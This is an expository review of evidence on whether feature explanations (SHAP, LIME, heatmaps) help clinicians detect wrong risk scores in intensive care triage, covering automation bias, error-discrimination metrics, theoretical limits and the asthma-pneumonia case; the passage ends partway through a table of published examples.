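# Do feature explanations help clinicians catch wrong risk predictions in intensive care triage?

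## Risk scores, feature explanations and how error-catching is measured

Intensive care triage means sorting very ill patients by how urgently they need an intensive care bed and how much they could benefit from one. Many hospitals support triage with a risk score, which is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will have a stated outcome, such as death or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), within a stated time. Some systems add a feature explanation, which shows how much each input, such as age or blood lactate, raised or lowered that patient's score. The designers hope that clinicians who see the inputs will notice when the score is wrong.

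The evidence so far suggests that clinicians who are shown feature explanations mostly do not notice when a prediction is wrong. Clinicians tend to like explanations and sometimes change their decisions because of them, but experiments have rarely shown them rejecting more of the wrong predictions while keeping the right ones. Much of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations, so results on working wards could be better or worse.

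### Three decisions and a threshold

A doctor called to a general ward has to decide whether to move a deteriorating patient to intensive care. A nurse with a list of twenty patients has to decide whom the team should see first. When the unit is full, somebody has to decide who is well enough to leave to make room for a new patient.

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 physicians at the Medical University of Vienna the records of 59 critically ill ward patients. The physicians rated each patient's chance of survival, saw a computed survival probability, and rated the patient again. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care in a scenario where the pandemic had left beds short. The instructions set no survival cut-off, but the physicians' choices came close to following one.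 In a statistical model fitted to those choices, the chance of admission to intensive care was 5% when the physician rated the patient's chance of survival at about 30%, 50% at about 51%, and 95% at about 71%.

Software usually applies a sharper cutoff. A hospital sets a threshold, such as a 20% risk of deterioration within 24 hours, and the software flags every patient at or above it. A patient at 21% gets a review and one at 19% does not, although their predicted risks are nearly the same.

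The threshold also determines which predictions count as wrong. A prediction is falsely low if it is below the threshold and the patient goes on to have the outcome, and falsely high if it is above the threshold and the patient does not. When a patient labelled "low risk" with a score of 15% deteriorates, the label was wrong but the score was not necessarily, because 15 in every 100 patients with that score will deteriorate if the model is well calibrated. Some wrong labels are therefore impossible to spot beforehand, with or without an explanation.

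Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the system flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag). The trade-off is hard because the outcomes are rare. In the 163,050 Danish hospital admissions they studied, 2.44% of patients had sepsis, 1.68% had acute lung injury and 0.75% had acute kidney injury. Suppose, for illustration, that a sepsis threshold gives 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 10,000 such admissions, 244 patients have sepsis, of whom the system flags 195 and misses 49. It also flags 976 patients without sepsis, so five in every six flags come from falsely high scores.

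The harm these errors cause depends on how the score is used. In an early warning system, a falsely low prediction can delay antibiotics or ventilation because the team attends to other patients. A falsely high prediction leads to a review and some blood tests, may take up a bed that another patient needed, and makes staff slightly less willing to take the next alarm seriously. When beds are scarce and the score estimates the chance of dying even with treatment, the harms are reversed, because a falsely high prediction may send a patient who would have survived to palliative care, while a falsely low one gives a bed to someone whom intensive care could not save. Discharge resembles early warning, except that a patient with a falsely low score is moved away from the staff and monitors that would have caught the error.

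### What a feature explanation displays

Lauritsen and colleagues argued that clinicians need to understand a model's reasoning so that they can trust it and identify individual cases in which it may be wrong. Their early warning system used 33 inputs (27 laboratory values and six vital signs). For a patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, it displayed the ten inputs that had contributed most, with fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin as the most important. This is a local explanation, which covers one prediction. The system also produced a global explanation, which shows which inputs matter to its predictions across all patients. The study reported the model's accuracy and showed what the explanations looked like, but left comparing how well clinicians understand different explanations to later work.

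Their system used its own method for tracing a score back to the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a more familiar method, SHAP. It divides a prediction among its inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

A model with two inputs is enough to see how it works. Suppose that the predicted risk of death is:

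- 10% with neither input known
- 30% with lactate alone
- 20% with blood pressure alone
- 60% with both

The 10% is the base value, the average prediction for a patient about whom the model has no information. SHAP has to account for the 50 points between that and 60%. The difficulty is that the credit due to each input depends on which one comes first. If lactate comes first, it takes the risk from 10% to 30% and earns 20 points, and blood pressure then takes it from 30% to 60% and earns 30. If blood pressure comes first, it earns only 10 points, and lactate earns 40. SHAP averages over both orders:

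Lactate: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points

Blood pressure: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points

The display therefore shows bars of +30 for lactate and +20 for blood pressure, which add up to the 50 points. The same principle applies to *n* inputs. The method weights the change in prediction when an input joins a set *S* of the others by |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!, the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before that input. Thirty-three inputs have about 8.6 billion subsets, so in practice software approximates the values.

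Most models cannot make a prediction from "lactate alone" because they also need values for the other inputs, such as blood pressure. SHAP handles a missing input by averaging the model's predictions over the values that input might have taken. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, although lactate and blood pressure are not independent in a patient in shock.

Lundberg and Lee justified the averaging by proving that, among explanations that add up a number for each input, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers sum to the actual prediction, an absent input gets zero, and if the model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its number does not fall. But meeting these conditions does not make the bars a full description of the model. In the example, lactate by itself adds 20 points and blood pressure by itself adds 10, which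 would bring the risk to 40%. The other 20 points come from having both findings together, and the averaging splits them evenly. A different model, in which lactate alone took the risk to 40%, blood pressure alone took it to 30% and the combination added nothing extra, would produce the same two bars.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example closer to what a clinician would see. The average patient has a risk of 10% and this patient has 15%; age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1. They caution that these numbers describe associations the model has learned, not causes, so the subtracted point is not evidence that the medication protects patients.

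LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and displays each input's weight as a bar. The bars need not add up to the prediction, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that small changes in how the software generates the copies can change the explanation for the same patient.

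The equivalent for images such as chest X-rays is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues produced something similar by dividing a picture into patches, greying out different combinations of them, and recording which patches the model's answer depended on. The result shows which part of the image mattered, but the reader still has to work out what in that part affected the prediction.

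The case for all these displays goes back to a small example in the LIME paper. A model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. A doctor can then use knowledge of flu that the model lacks to accept or reject the prediction. This check depends on the doctor stopping to look at the explanation and on wrong predictions having odd-looking reasons. Often the reasons will not look odd, because the inputs can be sensible even when the score is wrong.

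### Why clinicians might not look

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without looking for evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the professional fails to act because no prompt came. In triage, admitting a patient because of a falsely high score is a commission error, and passing over a patient whose falsely low score raised no flag is an omission error.

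Omission errors may be the harder ones to prevent. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system classes a case as normal. The article also describes automation complacency, a related state in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks to do and their shift is nearly over. All three conditions can occur on a ward near the end of a night shift.

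Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and the error rate was high, so these figures are not estimates for any real product.

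This also happens outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Trust and influence

Feature explanations should count as a remedy only if measurement shows that they help clinicians catch wrong risk predictions, and the two most convenient measures do not test this.

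One way to measure error-catching is to ask clinicians how far they trust the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI and argues that such ratings do not show whether anyone relied on the AI at the right moments. Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, and may grow simply because the system tends to agree with the user, whereas error-catching happens case by case. A clinician who rates a system highly could still reject its few bad predictions, and one who gives it a low rating could accept them all because the ward is busy.

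The other measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance between a first judgement and the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

Weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

A physician who first puts a patient's survival at 40%, sees a computed figure of 70% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of a possible 30 points, so the weight of advice is 0.33. A weight of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the physician adopted it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. People gave more weight to advisers whose description suggested good advice (0.48) than to those whose description suggested poor advice (0.32). The accuracy of the advice did not independently predict how much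 weight people gave it, although only about a third of the results contained enough information to check.

In the Vienna experiment, physicians remembered trusting an AI system more when it explained its predictions, but the explanation did not detectably increase the system's influence on them. Both supposed AI systems gave the same survival probability for a given patient, and one added a chart of influential factors. Laxar and colleagues had expected the chart to move physicians further towards the advice, but the median weight on the advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without, a difference well within chance. When asked months later how much they had trusted each system, the physicians gave a median of 7 out of 10 for the one with the chart and 4 for the one without. The chart contained no real information about the prediction, since its values were random and some of its factors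 were fictional. Recollections gathered so long afterwards deserve some discount, though it is hard to see why forgetting would favour the chart.

Weight on advice at least records behaviour, but its formula does not account for whether the advice is correct. Suppose half of a system's advice is good and half is bad. A physician who moves 0.4 of the way towards every piece of advice catches none of the errors, yet has the same average weight, 0.4, as one who catches them all by ignoring the bad advice and moving 0.8 of the way towards the good.

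The average can also mislead in smaller ways. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that a mean weight may suggest steady compromise when people are using a mixture of strategies. The Vienna physicians did not move in 30% of cases and made a median move of halfway in the rest, so the overall figure of about a third describes neither habit. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, so a clinician who saw a foolish explanation and became more confident in the opposite view would look the same as one who had ignored it.

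### Error discrimination

A measure of error-catching must account for whether each prediction was right. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the model's prediction or recommendation. Error discrimination is the override rate when the model is wrong minus the override rate when it is right. A clinician who overrides 60% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones has an error discrimination of 40 percentage points. A clinician who overrides every prediction, or none, scores zero, which is appropriate because neither is distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

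Whether a 40-point gap between the two override rates helps patients depends on the base rate, meaning how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. A clinician who overrides 60% of the wrong predictions corrects 60 errors and leaves 40. Overriding 20% of the 900 correct predictions adds 180 new errors. The final decisions are then wrong for 220 patients, compared with 100 if the clinician had always followed the model.

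The same clinician looks much better beside a worse model:

| Wrong predictions per 1,000 | Errors caught | Right predictions overturned | Wrong decisions after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 220 |
| 250 | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| 400 | 240 | 120 | 280 |

With 250 errors, the clinician's overrides correct as many decisions as they spoil, and with 400 they prevent a net 120 wrong decisions. For the model with 100 errors, overriding helps only if the clinician overturns fewer than about 7% of the right predictions (60 out of 900). The more accurate the model, the more selective the clinician has to be for human review to work as a safeguard.

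Some triage errors are worse than others, which a simple count ignores. In the first row of the table, clinicians overturn three right predictions for each error they catch. Most hospitals would gladly accept that ratio if each error caught were a case of sepsis the model had missed and the three wrong overrides led only to needless bedside reviews, but they should not accept it if those overrides wrongly denied three patients a bed. A good study therefore reports the override rates for falsely low and falsely high predictions separately, alongside the difference between overrides of wrong and right predictions.

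An explanation helps clinicians catch errors if it makes them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, not if it only makes them more or less willing to accept advice in general. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice with and without written explanations. With explanations, participants followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, against 69.9% without) and overrode incorrect advice less often (37.7%, against 40.0%). The paper found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance differently for correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.387), and it cautions against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart, even though error discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, rose from 9.9 to 12.3 points. Participants mostly accepted slightly more advice of both kinds. When a model is usually right, that alone raises the number of correct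 decisions, so overall accuracy is also a poor guide to error-catching.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to estimate separately how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and how inclined they are to take advice in general. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer and colonoscopy but nothing from intensive care, people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When the advice was incorrect, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. In these disagreements, they therefore overrode 66% of the correct advice and 80% of the incorrect advice, an error discrimination of 14 points. The overrides largely reflected a general reluctance to change their minds. The four datasets that also had explanations showed no clear overall pattern of better discrimination.

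Those percentages cover only cases in which the person had first reached a different answer from the AI. A clinician who has already reached the same answer as the model is not influenced by its score, whether the score is right or wrong. To separate agreement from influence, researchers have to collect a judgement before they reveal the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. The participants in 20 of the 22 were also novices at the task. On a ward, the score is often on the screen when the clinician opens the chart, so there is no record of what the clinician would have thought without it.

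## What a feature explanation can and cannot reveal about an error

To reject a wrong risk score for a good reason, a clinician needs knowledge that the model lacked or misused. As in the flu example, feature explanations can help because clinicians may know things the model does not, such as what happened to a patient an hour ago or which drugs she takes. But software computes an explanation from only the model and its inputs, so the explanation adds no data about what will happen to her. How much it helps depends on what went wrong with the score and on what the clinician knows.

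### A patient with a high lactate

Suppose a model puts a ward patient's risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours at 62%, and the hospital reviews everyone at 30% or above. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds of 0 mean a risk of 50%, and −2.2 means about 10%. In a simple model such as a logistic regression, each input adds its own amount to the log-odds whatever the others are, so the bars show exactly how the model reached its score:

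| Input | Bar (log-odds) | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.2 | 10% |
| Lactate | +1.6 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Age | +0.5 | −0.1 | 48% |
| Breathing rate | +0.4 | +0.3 | 57% |
| Blood pressure | +0.2 | +0.5 | 62% |

Lactate accounts for 1.6 of the 2.7 points above the baseline. If its bar had been zero, the total would have been −1.1, a risk of 25%, and the software would not have prompted a review.

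At least three kinds of patient could produce this display. One is going into septic shock, and her lactate is high because her circulation is failing. Another has a normal lactate, but her blood sample sat too long before analysis and the cells in the tube kept producing lactate. A third had a seizure half an hour before the blood test; her muscles released the lactate, and most of it will clear within an hour or two. Suppose that the right estimate for the last two patients is about 25%, while 62% may even be too low for the patient in shock. The bars are identical because the model received the same four numbers each time.

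The display can still help a doctor who knows about the seizure. The doctor can see that most of the score comes from a lactate value with a harmless cause, subtract its contribution of 1.6, and get 25%. Without the bars, the doctor would know that the lactate and the score were both high, but not how much the lactate had raised the score. If breathing rate and blood pressure had contributed most of the score, the seizure would have been no reason to dismiss it.

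All of this depends on the doctor knowing about the seizure. If nobody mentioned it at handover, the longest bar represents a finding that any doctor would take seriously, so the explanation makes the falsely high score more convincing.

### The argument that explanations add nothing

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation cannot improve the expected result for an ideal decision-maker who already has the patient's features and the model's prediction. This decision-maker knows how often every combination of features, prediction and outcome occurs, and always takes the action with the best expected result. The explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, so a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that it cannot add information that is useful for a decision.

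The same point holds for an ordinary clinician who sees only the display. Suppose 100 patients have exactly the bars in the table. If the model is well calibrated, 62 of them will need intensive care and 38 will not, so 38 of the predictions are falsely high. Because all 100 displays are identical, the expected share of overrides is the same among the 62 right predictions as among the 38 wrong ones, however many the clinician overrides. The expected error discrimination is therefore zero, and the clinician would need information beyond the bars to do better.

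No clinician resembles the proof's ideal agent. Nobody can run a model with 33 inputs in their head, and most clinicians have never been told how the model treats lactate. The proof also implies that an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the *prediction* itself, so by that standard a hospital would have no reason to use risk scores. Guo and colleagues accept that clinicians fall short of this ideal. They conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that people fail to extract everything the features contain, and that the explanation will help them extract more.

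They also calculated, without involving any doctors, how much better use of the available information could improve decisions in one medical example, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A doctor chooses whether to order a biopsy, and the decision scores 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it finds none and 0.5 if the doctor does not order one. Perfect use of the features raised the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter more than the best policy that ignored them. On their own, SHAP and LIME explanations provided less of this gain than explanations that showed similar past cases, and every type provided far less than the total. Explanations could therefore help, but nearly all the benefit would have to come from doctors making better use of the patient's own data.

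*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person might understand: what the model predicts, what the true answer is, and where the two differ. It argues that an explanation can improve a person's understanding of the model's prediction without any special assumptions, but can improve their understanding of the true answer or the model's errors only if they bring relevant knowledge of their own. For example, the doctor can see from the bars how the model treated the lactate, but he needs to know about the seizure to recognise the mistake.

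That knowledge can also make errors harder to catch. In experiments that accompanied the theory, participants agreed with predictions more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. A high lactate matches clinicians' intuitions about a deteriorating patient, so on this evidence we should expect them to agree more often with all three scores, including the two that are wrong.

### Whether the bars describe the model

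The doctor can correctly subtract 1.6 to allow for the seizure because the constructed model simply adds up its inputs. More flexible models, such as neural networks, don't work this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for these models, the bars may not show what the model would do if an input changed.

Their theorem covers explanation methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its bars sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction over some baseline set of patients. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the bar it would have had if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties.

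The theorem also requires two assumptions. The baseline set has to include some input values outside the small range around the patient that the user is asking about. The type of model also has to be flexible enough to take the shape in question near the patient and vary freely elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of ordinary size but not of linear models.

Suppose a user looks at the bar for lactate to judge whether the score would rise or fall if the lactate were slightly higher. By the theorem, if a rule for reading the bars is right at least a fraction *a* of the time for any given model whose score would rise, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 1 − *a* of the time for models whose score would fall. The two guaranteed rates therefore add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves, with 50% for each.

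If a model's only input is lactate, completeness fixes the lactate bar at the prediction for this patient minus the average prediction. If the model gives 40% at a lactate of 4 and averages 10% over the baseline patients, the bar is +30 points. The bar doesn't depend on the slope of the curve at 4. Two models that both give 40% at 4 and average 10% produce the same bar, even if one rises to 50% at a lactate of 5 and the other drops to 30%. A long positive bar therefore doesn't guarantee that a higher lactate would raise the score. A model can also use lactate and still give it a bar of zero, if the prediction for this patient happens to equal the average.

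This result describes the worst case, and explanations might work better on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simpler methods that measure the local slope sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the tables held patient records (their subjects included wine, credit and chess), so the result for a hospital's sepsis model could differ.

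Running the model again is an easy way to avoid this problem when the doctor has a single question. If the software let the doctor enter a normal lactate and see the new score, the answer would be exact for any model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated evaluation, but broad questions require many more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out reliably whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to any of ten features.

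Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. Clinicians are most likely to want a second opinion on the score for these patients.

The theorem does not apply to the logistic regression in the lactate example, and the model's bars are accurate, but they are still identical for the shock, the late sample and the seizure.

### How the display looks for each source of error

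Some errors come from bad input, such as the late blood sample or a breathing rate typed into the wrong box. The display shows the same bar for a false value as it would if that value were true. An absurd value may stand out, but clinicians won't notice a believable one unless they know the correct value or have some reason to doubt the recorded one. The explanation does help them choose what to recheck, because it shows which inputs would matter most if they were wrong, and a repeat lactate takes minutes. However, long bars are a reasonable guide only to what might have made a score falsely high, and a poor guide to what might have made it falsely low. If the laboratory reports a lactate of 1 when the true value is 5, the bar is small or negative, and the clinician looks elsewhere.

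The seizure case is an example of **missing information**, because the model had no input for seizures. Missing information is more dangerous when it makes the score falsely low. Suppose a patient with a serious infection takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Her pulse is 78, but it would be 125 without the drug. The model receives her pulse but not her medication, and its bars are −0.6 for heart rate, +0.4 for age, +0.3 for breathing rate and +0.1 for lactate. The total is −2.0, a risk of 12%. With a pulse of 125, the heart rate bar might have been +0.9, giving a total of −0.5 and a risk of 38%, well above the threshold for review.

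The display for this patient makes medical sense, because a normal pulse is usually reassuring. To catch the error, a clinician has to remember the beta-blocker, realise that it makes the pulse uninformative, and guess how much the score would change. The bar helps with the last step by showing that the pulse lowered her score. But a score of 12% does not trigger a review, and clinicians have little reason to open the explanation for a patient nobody is worried about.

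A feature explanation may give no weight to the feature that matters most for judging whether a prediction is wrong. *PERFEX* (Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman, 2022) presents a method for finding the circumstances in which a model tends to be wrong. The method takes cases with known answers and splits them repeatedly, choosing at each step the split that best separates cases the model gets right from cases it gets wrong. In one small example, a classifier used only the first of two features, but its accuracy depended on the second. It was 100% accurate when the second feature was at or below 10.96 and 72% accurate when it was above. An explanation of the classifier's predictions would give the second feature no weight, so a user who looked only at the explanation would not learn which predictions to doubt.

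**Misleading correlation.** A model can learn a pattern that holds in its training data for reasons that are unrelated to the patient's illness or that will not hold in use. For example, one pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Explanations should help most with this kind of error, because a clinician needs only ordinary medical knowledge to object when a bar points the wrong way or a heatmap highlights something irrelevant.

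In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this by planting faults in image models. They trained a model on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds, and it could sort sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals. The heatmaps passed this test because they highlighted the background.

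People were less successful. Fifty-four participants, acting as quality testers, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. When a classifier relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. Its median rating was 2 with two of the heatmap methods and 3 with the third. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong. A clinician cannot check a risk score this way, because the outcome has not happened yet.

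The heatmaps in that study were also easy to read for anyone who suspected the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the user does not know what to suspect. The researchers used a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background as planted faults, and their images included X-rays of hands and knees. The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew about them and chose images that contained them. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. The heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it.

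In the accompanying experiment, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers, and only some of them received a warning about possible faults. The median ratings for faulty and sound models, again out of 5, were:

| Display | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps were not effective, since participants did not clearly reject the faulty model even when they had been warned. That seems right, although the heatmaps did raise some doubt. Participants rated the faulty and sound models the same without a heatmap, but rated the faulty model a point lower with one. That rating was still neutral, which would not be enough to keep a faulty model off a ward.

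*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion. It proposes a different way to score explanation methods when the fault is unknown, and argues that some methods may be effective at detecting it. If so, their explanations contain information about the fault, but researchers would still need to show that a busy clinician can notice it.

Both planted-fault studies used images and had participants judge whole models. Faults may be easier to spot in a bar chart that names each feature. A bar labelled "hospital tag" would make the fault obvious, but one labelled "number of blood tests ordered" might not, even if the model had only learned that doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about.

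A model will produce a score even for a patient unlike anyone in its training data, such as a pregnant woman or a transplant recipient, and SHAP will divide up that score as it would any other. Nothing on the display marks the patient as unusual, so the clinician has to know who was in the training data. In the 2020 tests, Adebayo and colleagues ran pictures of clothing through models trained to recognise handwritten digits, animals or everyday objects. In some comparisons, the heatmaps looked much like those from a model trained on clothing, although the rankings of individual pixels were almost unrelated. Someone inspecting the heatmaps by eye could easily have missed that the model had been trained on different kinds of images.

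An explanation can also look decisive when the training data include many similar patients but the model still cannot tell them apart. Walraven and colleagues describe an imaginary doctor using a classifier that is right 76% of the time overall, but only 51% of the time in a band where the two classes overlap. They selected cases in this band that the classifier got wrong with a score of at least 0.8, and both SHAP and LIME rated one feature as far more important than the other. The doctor would see a high score and an apparently decisive reason, even though the classifier was little better than chance for similar patients.

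The demonstration proves that such cases exist, but it does not show how common they are, because Walraven and colleagues selected cases that were confident and wrong. They also did not compare these cases with explanations of correct predictions. As a remedy, they propose a message that accuracy is low for similar patients. This adds information that the bars lack, because it is based on known outcomes. By their formula, estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points requires outcomes for about 384 patients in each group.

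Some of the 38 falsely high predictions in the group of 100 are wrong by chance. In these cases, the display looks the same as it does for a correct prediction, and the clinician could not know anything more that would reveal the error.

### Explanations as a way of checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system claims that a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and explains its claim by drawing a line through the maze. Finding a route is slow, but checking whether the line crosses a wall is quick. Even a poor system is useful in this case, because the person can quickly reject its mistakes.

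Feature importance shows which inputs influenced the model's answer, but checking those inputs does not settle whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that people cannot simply look for bad reasons instead, because a model may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the seizure and the beta-blocker. It may also be right for a bad reason, and a clinician who objects to that reason will overturn a correct prediction.

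To support the argument, they reviewed published studies covering 29 decision tasks and asked whether people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of the tasks, including every task that used feature importance. The combination did no better in 21 of these, including a study of sepsis treatment, and in the other three it did better with or without the explanation. In the remaining five tasks the explanation did allow verification, and the combination did better in all five.

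The table is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public, and the five successes were in puzzles and question-answering, where there is a correct answer to check. Their argument still fits triage well, because a clinician can verify a lactate reading by repeating the test but has no equivalent test for whether a patient will need intensive care tomorrow.

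Fok and Weld also object to judging people by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. They point out that two identical loan applicants may prompt identical advice, yet one repays and the other defaults. A person could accept the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong only by luck. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever was more *likely* to be right, their own judgment or the advice.

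The 100 patients with the same bars show how much this objection matters for error discrimination. Suppose that 20 of them had a late sample or a seizure, with a true risk of 25%, so that 5 of the 20 go on to need intensive care. The other 80 then include the remaining 57 who need it. A perfectly informed clinician finds all 20 and overrides their scores. That catches 15 of the 38 wrong predictions (39%) and overturns 5 of the 62 right ones (8%), for an error discrimination of 31 percentage points. No clinician with the same information could be expected to do better, because the five overrides that turned out badly were sound decisions and nobody could have detected the 23 falsely high predictions that remained.

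## Recorded cases of patients wrongly scored as low-risk or high-risk

In the best-known example of a faulty medical risk model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. This case supports making models readable more than it supports showing feature explanations to clinicians, because developers found the fault by inspecting a whole model, not by reviewing a patient's score.

### Asthma and pneumonia

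*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated as outpatients. The researchers tried several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced a list of readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients with pneumonia.

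That rule was true of the data, though any doctor would object to it. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who worked on the models, explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients.

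Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get this treatment and 20% would die without it. A model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records, and anyone who checks its low scores against recorded outcomes will count nearly all of them as correct. The scores become falsely low only when the hospital uses them to send asthmatics home, because those patients no longer get the care that kept their risk at 5%. A search for wrong predictions in past records could therefore have missed the model's most dangerous fault.

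Caruana says the researchers discovered the asthma pattern because they could read the rules. He reasons that the neural network, which had no rules to read, had probably learned the same pattern. The team decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Correcting the network for asthma would not have been enough, because the team could not tell which other bad patterns it had learned that did not appear in the rules.

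Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* describes a later approach to the same problem, the generalised additive model. This kind of model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a developer can inspect every curve and remove any that makes no medical sense. However, removing the asthma effect does not show how dangerous pneumonia is for untreated asthmatics. Measuring that would require leaving them untreated, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical.

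A feature explanation could have alerted a doctor to this error by showing that asthma had lowered an asthmatic patient's predicted risk, which would have been an excellent reason to distrust the score. But the doctor would have seen the asthma bar only if it was long enough to appear, since some displays show only the largest contributors, and only if they opened the explanation for a patient the software had just labelled low-risk. Developers who read the whole model don't depend on either condition, and they can correct the fault for every later patient.

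### Which patients appear in published examples

Papers that present a new risk model often include explanations for a few individual patients. The model scored many of these patients correctly, so the papers are a less useful source of recorded errors than they could be.

Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, built models that predict at emergency triage whether a patient will need a hospital bed. They tested them on 183,789 visits to three Mayo Clinic emergency departments in 2024. The best model flagged 79% of the patients whom doctors later admitted and left unflagged 78% of those who went home. That works out at about 12,500 falsely low predictions and 27,400 falsely high ones. The paper displays SHAP explanations for four patients, with a threshold of 50%:

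| Age | Score | Other influential inputs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 85% | Oxygen saturation 89%, shortness of breath, diastolic blood pressure 66 | Admitted |
| 76 | 74% | Diastolic blood pressure 51, oxygen saturation 94% | Admitted |
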